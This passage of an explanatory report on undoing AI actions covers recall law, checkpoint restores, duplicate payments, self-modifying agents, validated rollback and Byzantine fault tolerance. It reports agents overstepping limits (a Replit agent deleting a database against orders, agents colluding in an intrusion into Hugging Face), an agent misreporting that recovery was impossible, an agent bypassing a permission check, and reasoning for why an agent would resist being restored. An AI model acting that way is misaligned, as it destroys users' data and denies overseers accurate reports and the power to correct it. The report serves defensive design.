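| Withdrawal and recall | A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| Suspension by users | An organisation with reason to think that its use of a system poses a risk must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities |

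The Act requires resilience but not redundancy, which is only one permitted way of achieving it, so a provider could comply without any backup plan. The rule on stopping assumes that the system has a safe state, which some systems lack.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

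Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall these models. It can fine providers that do not comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, but it does not require them to withdraw anything.

The AI Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider or its removal from service. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can remove it from service by switching it off. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the files and warn everyone known to have downloaded them. This would arguably meet the definition even if thousands of copies kept running.

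## Undoing what an AI agent has already done

Withdrawing a faulty model stops it from doing further harm, but the emails it has sent and the orders it has placed remain. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse them either, and can do new harm because the restored agent has no record of what it did after that state.

### The output commit problem

Suppose a program sends a message, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the message. If the receiver is another program in the same system, it can go back too, as the shop's stock program did, but a bank or a customer cannot. So before a program sends a message to the outside world, it has to make sure that no later recovery will leave it in a state where it has not sent the message. Engineers call this the output commit problem and have worked on it since at least the 1980s.

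The most direct answer is to delay each message until the program has saved its state or logged everything needed to reconstruct it. This deals with crashes, but it doesn't help an operator who finds out on Friday that the program has been sending wrong bills since Tuesday and wants to restore the state from before the first one. To guard against that kind of fault, the program would have to hold each message until someone has had time to notice a mistake. Suppose people take 20 minutes on average to notice a bad email, with the exponential distribution used earlier for detection delays. Holding every email for 30 minutes then stops 1 − e^(−30/20), or 78%, of the bad ones. Stopping 99% would require holding every email for 92 minutes, which is a long time for a customer waiting for a reply.

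A crash can also come after the save, either just before or just after the message is sent. The restarted program has no record of whether the message went out, so it has to send it again, and designers try to make the repeat harmless. Some requests are already harmless to repeat, such as setting a thermostat to 20 degrees. For payments, the program attaches a unique reference number and uses the same number if it retries. When the bank receives a number it has already seen, it returns the original receipt and doesn't move the money again.

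The remaining answer is compensation, like the shop's refunds. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked this out for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A saga is a long transaction split into short steps, each with a compensating step prepared in advance. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the finished steps in reverse order. An agent that organises a conference might book a hall, order catering and then email 200 invitations. If the caterer is full, the saga cancels the hall. This doesn't fully restore the earlier situation, since the hall may keep a deposit and may have turned someone else away. A compensation can also fail, so the system must be able to repeat it safely.

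The order of the steps matters because the agent can't really compensate for sent invitations. It can only send a correction, which some people will read too late. If the hall and the catering each fall through 5% of the time, an agent that sends the invitations first will have to correct nearly 10% of them (1 − 0.95²). An agent that sends them last avoids these corrections.

### Rewind, repair, replay

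Aaron Brown and David Patterson combined several of these ideas in *Undo for Operators* (2003), which describes an email server whose operator can undo a mistake without losing the mail that has arrived since. The operator's work has three stages:

1. *Rewind.* Restore all of the server's data to a time before the mistake.
2. *Repair.* Fix the cause, for example by installing a missing virus filter.
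3. *Replay.* Have the server repeat, from a log, everything that users and outside senders have asked of it since then.

The log holds requests such as "deliver this message" instead of changes to the disk, so the repaired server can carry them out again and filter out the virus this time. But people have already seen the original results, and a message that someone read on Tuesday may no longer be there. Brown and Patterson dealt with this by leaving the user an explanation. That is reasonable for email, where people tolerate late and missing messages, but would be much less acceptable for a stock exchange. Rollback also doesn't retrieve mail that the server had already sent to other companies.

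### A payment made twice

Replay works for the email server because it repeats recorded requests. An AI agent restored from a checkpoint usually queries its model for the next step, and the model may generate a slightly different request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the possible consequences with an agent asked to pay Bob $500.

| Event | What the agent has on record | What the bank has on record |
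|---|---|---|
| The framework saves a checkpoint | Bob's payment is due | Nothing |
| The model writes reference number A, and the agent pays | $500 paid, reference A | $500 to Bob, reference A |
| The agent crashes while confirming the receipt | Nothing | $500 to Bob, reference A |
| The framework restores the checkpoint | Bob's payment is due | $500 to Bob, reference A |
| The model writes reference number B, and the agent pays | $500 paid, reference B | $1,000 to Bob, references A and B |

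The bank's duplicate check works as designed, but it compares reference numbers, and no earlier request used B. Such checks depend on a program sending the same request when it retries. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word does not guarantee this, because small rounding differences in the processors can change its output. The bank can't safely compare names and amounts instead, since a customer may want to pay Bob $500 twice.

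In a test with a simulated bank, an agent running on Qwen3-32B paid twice in all ten trials that included a restore from a checkpoint, and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials with one model are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though ten out of ten would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 74%. The checkpoint came immediately before the payment, which is the worst place for it. The test shows that the problem is real, but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

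An easy precaution is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, compute the reference number from the invoice number. A restored agent then sends the same number again, and the bank recognises it. This works for invoices, but many requests have no such identifier. If a user says "order more printer paper", nothing in the request distinguishes a retry from a second order.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, a log kept outside the agent, where a restore doesn't affect it. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times. If the new call has the same purpose as an old one, the program returns the recorded reply instead of sending the call. If the amount or the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until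 someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.

They have not built this system, and the comparing model could suppress a payment that the user wanted or let a duplicate through. But the log is useful even without that model. If the program writes down each request before sending it, as a database does with its changes, an operator can look up the exact request after a crash and resend it with its original reference number, so the bank's ordinary duplicate check works.

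Restoring an earlier state can also revive permissions that have since lapsed, so services should check a permission against their own current records each time an agent uses it.

### What agent frameworks can restore

Developers usually build agents on a framework, software that runs the model, passes its requests to tools and saves its progress. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 checkpoint systems for agents by what they mainly save.

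| What the checkpoint saves | Examples | What a restore leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own records, such as the conversation and finished tasks | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files, running programs and outside effects |
| The files in a project | Cline, Hermes | Running programs, files elsewhere and outside effects |
| A whole virtual machine, including its memory | E2B | Outside effects |

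After a restore, LangGraph runs all the later steps again, including their calls to tools. Hermes leaves files larger than 10 MB out of its checkpoints and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both, so the history can easily end up not matching the files.

Zheng and colleagues looked for problems with external effects in 12 frameworks and coding tools. They found at least 45 reported issues, with some for every tool. CrewAI users reported emails being sent twice, and users of n8n, a tool for automating office work, reported repeated charges. The documentation of Google's framework warns that rewinding does not undo external effects. The issue reports don't show how common these problems are, and some describe ordinary bugs unrelated to restoring an earlier state. The more important finding is that none of the 12 guarantees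 that a tool call takes effect exactly once, so each developer has to prevent duplicates separately.

Research has paid little attention to recovery until recently. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. They counted 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 that offer any form of rollback. The 27 include three different things:

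- Internal-state rollback, which takes back something the agent has stored, such as a wrong fact in its notes.
- Workflow rollback, which compensates for the finished steps of a half-completed task, as a saga does.
- External-effect rollback, which reverses something that has already happened outside, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider this the rarest of the three and the most important.

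No work in the survey from before 2025 offered rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. None reported how often recovery succeeds after stored information has gone bad, or what resources it requires. The figure of 27 works offering rollback is only an estimate. Two people who classified a sample separately agreed on just 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering it. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be far below 269.

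### Rewinding an agent that is stuck

Two later systems do come with measurements, but they have a slightly different purpose, which is to help an agent that has made a mistake finish its task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and project files together at every decision. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the conversation and files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

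On 82 engineering tasks, rewinding raised the success rate of agents running on GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue of image files while leaving six deliberately damaged test files untouched. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. Without rewinding, the agent could make new damaged files but not recover the originals. When it could rewind, it returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its finished repairs and completed the task.

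Most users would probably see a smaller gain. Zhuang and colleagues adapted the 82 tasks from five existing sets, turning each into a long chain of related requirements that often involves operations ordinary tools cannot undo. After each attempt, a checking program also reported the first missed requirement to the agent. On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of those five sets, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

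When Zhuang and colleagues switched off file restoration and rewound only the conversation, the agent's success rate fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% it achieved without any rewinding. A partial restore can be worse than none because the agent resumes with a history that no longer matches its surroundings. Their system restores only the files in the project folder, so the same mismatch occurs whenever the agent has changed something outside that folder.

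An agent that goes back to an earlier state also needs to keep the right information. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewing model checks at intervals whether the agent should go back. The system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem and carries over general lessons but not statements about the abandoned situation. For example, "the drawer is locked" may be worth keeping, but "I have the key" is false if the agent picked up the key after the checkpoint.

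Averaged over three sets of tasks, the success rate was 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, depending on the model. For one model on simulated science experiments, neither rollback nor the lessons helped much alone. It succeeded 67.89% of the time without any recovery method, 69.37% with rollback, 70.48% with the lessons and 76.75% with both.

These tasks took place mostly in simulated worlds that can be fully restored to an earlier state. For a payment, the rule about what to keep has to be reversed. The agent must remember "I have paid Bob" because it is still true after the restore, even though it describes the abandoned attempt. A developer who adds such a system to an agent that handles money would have to mark every outside effect as a fact that survives rollback.

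### Checking whether a restore is safe

A framework could also refuse unsafe restores. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for deciding which restores are safe. In its example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses supplier R and authorises payment. Then it returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored state shows neither the approval nor the purchase, so the agent might ask for a second approval or pay a second supplier.

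To prevent this, the program that runs the agent keeps a record that the agent cannot change. The record must contain four things:

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which calls refer to the same action, so that a repeated approval request counts as the old one
- what the agent has already had authorised, and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that is under way during the restore.

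Zheng and colleagues prove that all four are needed, because if any one were missing, two situations that need opposite answers would look the same. Their checker lists every way the task could still finish within the rules. It removes any that could leave a required result out of reach, and allows whatever remains. If nothing remains, it rejects the restore and gives a proof that no safe way exists. They verified the core of the method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

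In their tests, accepting a change took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model needs to answer. The time grows quickly with the number of steps when they can happen in any order. Listing the 720 possible orders of six steps took about 50 milliseconds, and at the same rate the 3.6 million orders of ten steps would take over four minutes.

A more serious limit is that someone has to describe the task's possible steps in advance, and every tool call has to pass through the trusted program. This works for a purchasing procedure but not for an agent with a web browser and a general instruction to be helpful, because nobody can list everything it might do. The check also only prevents a bad restore, so if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier, someone still has to get the money back.

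### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

Whether a person can undo an agent's action mostly depends on preparations made beforehand. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, suggests questions for anyone who builds an agent, including what damage its tools could do, whether each damaging action can be undone, and who should do the repair. The answers can be turned into a procedure:

1. List every action that the agent's tools and permissions allow, including those that nobody intends it to take.
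2. Class an action as reversible if someone can put the old state back from a copy that the agent cannot delete, and has tried doing so.
3. Class it as compensable if a new action would offset most of the harm. Write down what that action is, who would take it and by when.
4. Class everything else as irreversible, including any action whose effects are uncertain.
5. Replace irreversible actions with milder ones where possible. The agent can write a draft instead of sending an email, or move files to a bin that empties after 30 days.
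6. Block the irreversible actions that remain until a person has approved the exact request.

| Action | Usual class | What puts it right | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing project files | Reversible | The previous version | The agent can delete old versions |
| Deleting a database | Reversible | A tested backup | The agent can delete the backup |
| Placing an order | Compensable | Cancelling it | The deadline for cancelling passes |
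| Paying an invoice | Compensable | A refund | The payee refuses or disappears |
| Revealing a password | Compensable | Changing the password | Someone uses it first |
| Emailing customers | Irreversible | Only a correction | Customers act on the first email |
| Publishing private data | Irreversible | Nothing | More people copy it |

The last column shows why the classes need regular review. An order is compensable only while the cancellation deadline has not passed and there are enough staff to cancel it, as with the purchasing agent that had to stop at 800 orders between inspections.

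A person asked to approve 200 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading, so the fifth step is worth a lot of effort. Each approval should name the recipient and the amount and be valid for one use. The tool or the permissions must also block unapproved actions, because a model might not follow an instruction to ask first.

### What people could undo in three incidents

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build software by instructing an AI, deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. As Vanlightly recounts, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, because a usable copy had survived. An operator should have a written list of what can be restored, and should not ask the agent that did the damage.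 Lemkin would have lost the data if the agent had also been able to delete the copy and had done so.

A few days later, a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved each file to a location that did not exist, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the missing folder. They could not be recovered because there was no copy, though one made before the first command would have made them easy to restore. Vanlightly concludes that the errors that lead an agent to do damage can also make it unfit to repair that damage, and that recovery may need people or separate systems.

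The much larger intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other during a cybersecurity evaluation and about 700 of them had taken part in the intrusion.

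OpenAI could stop the agents. A company in Hugging Face's position can also rebuild its servers from clean copies and replace its passwords and keys so that the old ones no longer work. Restoring all 1,200 agents to their state on 10 July would not have reversed any of the effects on Hugging Face. It could also have destroyed evidence, since METR's investigators relied on records of the agents' actions and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An operator should copy an agent's current state before rolling it back.

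An operator can't replace exposed private data the way it can replace a password. When an agent has read a company's private files or a customer's personal details, its operator can delete every copy it finds, which may well stop the data from spreading. But the operator can't prove that it has found every copy, and nobody can make disclosed data secret again.

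## Rolling back a system that changes itself

An agent can also change itself in lasting ways. It may write notes for later tasks, save a procedure that worked, or rewrite part of its own program. Engineers call such an agent a self-modifying system. It is harder to roll back than an ordinary product release because it may change many times a day without an engineer choosing the changes, and later changes build on earlier ones.

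### What a restore point has to contain

The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of a system that perform its tasks from the parts that decide how it will change next, and a restore point has to cover both.

| Part | A change the agent might make | What the restore point must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that a customer always approves refunds | Every note, with its source and date |
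| Skills (saved procedures) | Saves a way round a failed login | Each skill, the experience behind it, and the skills that call it |
| Tools | Adds a filter that runs before the others | The tools, their settings and permissions, and the order in which they run |
| Code | Skips a check to save time | All the code, and the versions of other software it relies on |
| Weights | Trains on its own successful answers | The weights, the training data and the optimizer's state |
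| Tests that judge changes | Gives more credit for speed | Every version of the tests, and the scores each one gave |
| Update procedure | Accepts new skills without a security check | The procedure, and who may approve changes to it |

An operator should judge every version of the agent by the current tests, even after restoring older code. If last month's tests are restored along with last month's code, they may miss the fault that prompted the rollback. The operator should still keep the old tests as a record, because a score can change when either the agent or its tests have changed. Scoring one saved version with both sets of tests shows how much of the difference comes from the tests.

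Even a complete restore point covers only a robot's software. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that damage to objects may persist after a rollback.

### Recording how to undo each change

A developer can have the agent log how to undo each change it makes to itself, as a database does, instead of copying the whole agent before every change. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. An undo program that always sets the limit back to 30 is wrong on a machine where the limit used to be 45, or where there was no limit. The log must therefore record the old value, or that there was none.

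Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, turn this into a general test. If s is the agent's state before a change m, the undo program u must satisfy

u(m(s), w(s), r) ≈ s,

where w(s) is the record made beforehand and r lists anything the change itself created, such as a network connection. The sign ≈ means equal apart from details like timestamps. The undo program has to work from many starting states as well as the one in which the agent wrote it. To pass, it had to succeed in at least 19 of 20 cases in each of two hidden sets.

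Sah and colleagues gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, 600 tasks that required it to change an agent and supply a way to undo the change. The change worked in 478 tasks, but 197 of those changes (41%) failed the undo test. The researchers then asked the model to repair the failed undo programs in the usual way, by telling it roughly what had gone wrong, but it fixed none of them.

The main obstacle was that the model had too few undo instructions. They covered settings, prompts, tools and the routing of requests, but not files, network connections or the order of a chain of filters. A separate solver with privileged information could undo only 48 of the 197 changes using these instructions, but 191 with a larger set. Given the larger set, the model undid 142 of the 143 changes that needed it. For the 48 changes where the smaller set was enough, telling the model exactly which parts of the state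 were still wrong raised its successes from none to 38.

This suggests, as a simple precaution, letting an agent make only the kinds of change that its undo instructions cover. But the experiment undid each change immediately, so it did not test whether an operator could undo a change after ten later ones depended on it.

### Faults that outlive their source

Gong and colleagues give an example of such dependence. A coding agent bypasses a permission check to finish a repair. If it keeps no record, the failure ends there. But suppose it saves the bypass as a skill, the skill scores highly because the repair worked, and other procedures start to call it. A developer then trains a new model on records of this work. Deleting the saved skill now does very little, because the other procedures and the new model still contain the bypass. The fault may not even be visible in the training data, as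 the experiment with number sequences showed.

Recovery therefore has to follow the fault to everything derived from it:

1. List the skills, procedures and models that used the faulty part, directly or through something else.
2. Stop using them until someone has tested them for the fault.
3. Repair or remove those that fail, and return the others to use.
4. Let the agent continue learning, and test again later to see whether the fault comes back.

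The list shows only where the fault could have gone. Two models may share a fault because they learned from the same bad document, even if neither learned from the other, so each needs its own test. Removing everything on the list without testing would be safer in one respect, but it could discard months of useful learning. Gong and colleagues describe MemTX, a system that makes selective repair easier by recording where each memory came from and what depends on it. MemTX also separates storing a statement from accepting it as true.

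An operator can measure how well a recovery plan works by planting a harmless error in a test copy of the agent. After the agent has learned from the error for a while, the operator removes the planted error and checks whether the agent still repeats it. Gong and colleagues consider deciding when recovery is complete an open problem, since a model can regain its old safety score while a skill derived from the error is still faulty.

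### Permission checks that a new rule made unsafe

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of rollback for self-changing software. In the experiments, AI models repeatedly rewrote small programs that must check permission before acting, such as before opening a file or using a tool. In each generation, the editing model received a program and proposed two new versions. A controller tested these alongside the current program and chose which one to run. In most experiments, the editing model's task was to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. The environment kept its own record of what each program did, and a program could not pass by refusing every request.

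A full permission check cost 12 units, while checking whether a user's access token had changed cost one. Under the original rules, an editor could safely save money by having the program remember an earlier answer and repeat the full check only if the token had changed.

After four generations, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules. Suppose Anna has passed some of her access on to Ben. Under one of the new rules, cancelling Anna's access also cancelled Ben's but left his token unchanged, so a program that checked only the token would still let him in. The other made permission depend on the resource's classification, which could also change without affecting the token.

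There were 72 histories, 24 for each of three editors. The new rules made the current program unsafe in 22 of the 24 histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse allowed work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The original program, which made a full check every time, was still correct in all 72 histories. In a separate experiment with unchanged rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs had been correct in all 792 generations, so a perfect record under the old rules did not ensure that programs would be safe under new ones.

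Zhang and colleagues then continued the 72 histories with different rules for choosing a program. Some controllers could choose from an archive of all saved versions.

| How the controller chose after the rule change | Unsafe at generation 10 | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kept editing the current program, with current tests | 0 | 72 |
| Chose from the archive by old test results | 22 | 32 |
| Re-tested only the version it gave the editor | 22 | 32 |
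| Re-tested only the versions it might run | 0 | 72 |
| Re-tested both | 0 | 72 |

The editors could therefore repair the fault, but the repair helped only if the controller chose it. The controllers that used old results made 132 unsafe choices between generations 5 and 10, and in 123 of those cases they could have chosen a newly written version that passed the current tests.

### Old scores in an archive

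The same thing happened with parts of two existing systems for improving programs, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both keep an archive of earlier programs with their scores. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories and introduced a new rule after eight rounds of editing. When the controller selected programs by their old scores, the same 22 unsafe programs stayed in use until round 100. In all 22 cases, the archive also contained a correct program.

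In one history, a program from round 3 scored 0.108 under the old tests but would have scored zero under the new ones. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were already in the archive, but the controller kept choosing the one from round 3. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores, the controller switched to the program from round 13 before the editor had written anything new.

In a comparison that ran to round 60, updating the scores reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to zero on the study's original tests. On independent tests, which combined events in ways the original ones did not, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe and 2 more made other mistakes. With old scores, 25 were unsafe on the independent tests. One of the three unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request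 A updated the shared number, so the outdated decision for request B looked current. Re-testing missed this fault because the original tests did not cover it.

### When every candidate fails

A controller may also find that the current program and both proposed replacements fail. Many controllers replace a program only when something better passes, so they leave the faulty one running. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on 42 programs that had become unsafe although the rules had not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each tried to repair all 42, and both proposals failed in 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and 8 of Sonnet's. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 of these cases, while keeping the current one restored it in none.

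This result is nearly inevitable. A program that has just failed will keep failing, and the original was correct because its rules still applied. Fourteen cases also give little evidence of how often the situation arises. In a longer experiment, controllers ran an already rejected program in 346 generations, 345 of them involving Qwen3 Coder. Better editors make the situation rarer, but a controller still needs a rule for it.

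The version a repair starts from can also affect whether it succeeds. When the editors that had produced the 42 faulty programs tried to fix them, 14 programs were still unsafe after six generations. When the same editors started from the original program instead, only one was unsafe after six generations. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet, the starting point made almost no difference. A developer with a weaker editor should probably give it the last sound version, even if the faulty one has more features.

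### How well validated rollback worked

Validated rollback combines these lessons. The controller runs only a version that passes today's tests, and pauses if none does. Meanwhile, the editor can keep working on a repair, but nobody runs it until it passes.

The usual practice of returning to the last version that passed its tests would have been much less reliable. In each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the most recent version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 made other mistakes, so the practice would have picked a bad version about half the time.

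They also tested a rule change that invalidated every saved version, including the original. Of 24 histories, 23 had a working repair after one generation, and the other had a working repair after two. In that history, a controller that paused did nothing for a generation, while one that kept the current program ran an unsafe program.

Self-improvement still made programs more efficient under validated rollback. In 288 histories of 12 generations each, with unchanged rules, validated rollback always ended with a correct program, and these programs needed on average 43.5% fewer resources to run than the originals. Controllers that tested less thoroughly at first and kept the current program when nothing passed reduced resource use by 60.9%, but only 193 of their 288 final programs were correct. Running the full tests from the first generation worked as well as validated rollback, presumably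 because a program that passes them remains a sound fallback as long as the rules stay the same.

The savings don't include the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the cheaper programs saved. When each version handled 100 batches, the total cost including tests was 35% below that of running the original program. An agent that changes itself before almost every task may therefore gain nothing from its changes if they are tested properly.

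These were small programs with precise rules, a correct original to return to, and editors that did not change. Few general-purpose agents have a correct original. Zhang and colleagues also tried validated rollback on agents that talk with airline and shop customers. The agents completed 176 of 320 test conversations at the start and 167 of 320 after six generations, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those agents changed only their instructions and how much of the conversation they kept, so the result does not show whether rollback would help after larger changes.

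### Deciding which changes to keep

A developer needs to roll back less often if fewer bad changes get in. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent may suggest any change but must not control the evidence for adopting it. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the proposed version, so that nobody can adjust it during the test.
2. Test it on fresh cases that played no part in its development.
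3. Require a worthwhile improvement over the current version on at least one main goal.
4. Require that no protected ability falls more than a set amount below a fixed reference version.
5. Reject it if it breaks a mandatory limit, such as a restriction on its permissions, however high its scores are.
6. Release it to a small share of users before adopting it permanently.

The fixed reference in the fourth step prevents gradual decline. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the one before, an ability can fall by 20 points over 20 updates without any update failing the test. If each update is instead compared with a fixed version, the total loss can't exceed the set amount. The developer will eventually need a newer reference, and Lonkar requires a separate test for it because each replacement allows some further loss.

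Strong evidence takes many tests. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how scores vary within their range. For the difference between two scores that each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over n tests is too high by t or more is at most

e^(−nt²/2).

To keep this chance below 5% for an error of two percentage points (t = 0.02), a developer needs about 15,000 paired tests for one measure of one proposed version. Less cautious methods need fewer, but an agent that proposes several changes a day would still need a lot of testing. Using an automatic judge adds work because Lonkar wants the developer to check its scores against a trusted procedure for every new version. Lonkar tested the method only in a statistical simulation, so its usefulness for real agents is unproven.

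An experiment on agents that learn to trade shows a possible drawback of stricter acceptance. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that adopted proposed skills freely with agents that first checked for improvement and for worse performance on earlier cases. It then tested all the proposed skills on unseen trading episodes. Here, a "harmful" update is one that made trading results worse, not one that did something unsafe.

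| | Free acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Agreement between the agent's own checks and the unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The last row explains the other two, because the agents' own checks poorly predicted later performance with or without safeguards. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards helped mainly by accepting fewer updates rather than by recognising the better ones. For an agent that can do serious damage, halving the harmful updates is probably worth the missed improvements. A developer who wants to block harmful updates without missing improvements would need better tests, because having the agent propose more candidates also widened the gap between the best proposal and the one it adopted.

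### The argument from constantly changing code

Some people doubt that backups can work for a system that rewrites itself. In their view, backups and redundancy succeed in aircraft because the code is not constantly changing. Engineers can test a version, keep a copy, and know that the aircraft is running the version they tested. A learning system may be different the next day, so yesterday's tests and backups may be of a version that is no longer running.

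They add that error correction requires defining an error. A computer can correct a flipped bit because stored check digits determine the right value, but nobody can list everything that would count as an error in a large neural network, or in an economy run by machines. Adding layers of control does not solve this, because each layer checks only for what its designers considered important. They conclude that nobody can rely on error correction to keep such a system safe.

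Zhang and colleagues' results support the premise. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs passed every test and then became unsafe because rewriting had removed a check that later mattered. But the results count against the conclusion, at least for small programs. A saved copy does not change when the running program does, and the original was still correct in all 72 histories. Re-testing also found a replacement that passed the original tests whenever the archive contained one.

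Code that never changes can also fail in new conditions, as Ariane 501's guidance software did after being taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Aircraft software does change, but engineers approve each new version before its release. A developer can treat an agent the same way, letting it write any number of new versions but running only approved ones. The code that runs is then a series of fixed releases, though the agent improves more slowly.

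The point about defining errors is harder to answer. Even after re-testing, three of the 48 programs in the archive study were unsafe in ways the original tests did not cover, and permission rules are far more precise than a rule like "give good medical advice". A model that never changes has the same problem, but self-modification makes it worse because each new version can fail in new ways that the existing tests do not cover.

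The argument is strongest for a system that can also rewrite its tests, its archive or the program that chooses what runs. Zhang and colleagues kept all of these outside the editor's control in their experiments and left editors that change themselves to future work. Gong and colleagues explain that an agent that saves one unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it, but an agent that removes the security check for new skills affects every skill it adopts afterwards. They recommend leaving approval of such a change to a person or system that the change cannot replace. An agent could remove the check simply because it slowed the agent down, so this precaution is necessary even if the agent has no tendency to resist correction.

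## Rolling back an AI that might prevent it

Fault tolerance mostly assumes faults that do not plan, such as a worn chip or a mistyped line of code. An agent that pursues a goal might plan ways to prevent its operators from restoring an older version. The closest thing engineers have to a defence is Byzantine fault tolerance, which handles parts that behave in the worst possible way, provided there are few enough of them.

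### Byzantine agreement

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine a commander and several lieutenants camped around a city, who communicate by messenger. Some may be traitors, who can send different messages to different colleagues. In a computer, the generals are processors and the traitors are faulty ones. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
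- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

Three generals cannot meet these conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Anna to attack, while Ben tells her that the commander ordered a retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Anna sees the same messages in both cases. She has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Ben has to retreat if the commander tells him to, so a treacherous commander can make Anna attack while Ben retreats.

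A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, f traitors require at least

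n = 3f + 1

generals. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for one traitor among four generals to 156 for two among seven.

Unforgeable signatures make the task easier because the lieutenants can show each other the commander's contradictory orders. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. But the method guarantees only that the loyal generals agree, so it guarantees nothing if every general is a traitor.

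The four-general method can fail only if at least two of the four processors turn traitor. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability that at least two do is about 0.06%. But if the four are copies of a single AI model, a harmful aim acquired in training makes all of them traitors. If there is a 1% chance that the model acquired such an aim, the probability of failure is 1%, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it.

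Using different models helps only if their aims differ, which the tests of correlated errors described earlier do not measure. Agents can also start working together while they are running, as about 700 of 1,200 did in the Hugging Face intrusion. With 1,200 members, a Byzantine fault-tolerance method without signatures can tolerate at most 399 traitors.

### Why an agent might resist being restored

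Suppose a company's purchasing agent has learned to care only about low prices, and the company wants to restore last month's version, which also considered whether suppliers were safe. The restored version would pay more, so the present agent's goal gives it a reason to prevent the restore if it can do so easily. The agent needs only a goal and enough understanding to predict what its replacement will do. It doesn't have to fear death or be attached to itself.

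Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the argument in general terms. He expected almost all goal-seeking systems to protect their utility functions, which are the rules that score outcomes for them, from modification. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that it makes no difference if the agent knows its designers meant to give it another goal. The correction still scores badly under the goal it has. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things, which for a rollback would mean the following:

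1. It tolerates the restore, and preferably helps with it.
2. It does not deceive or manipulate the people who decide on the restore.
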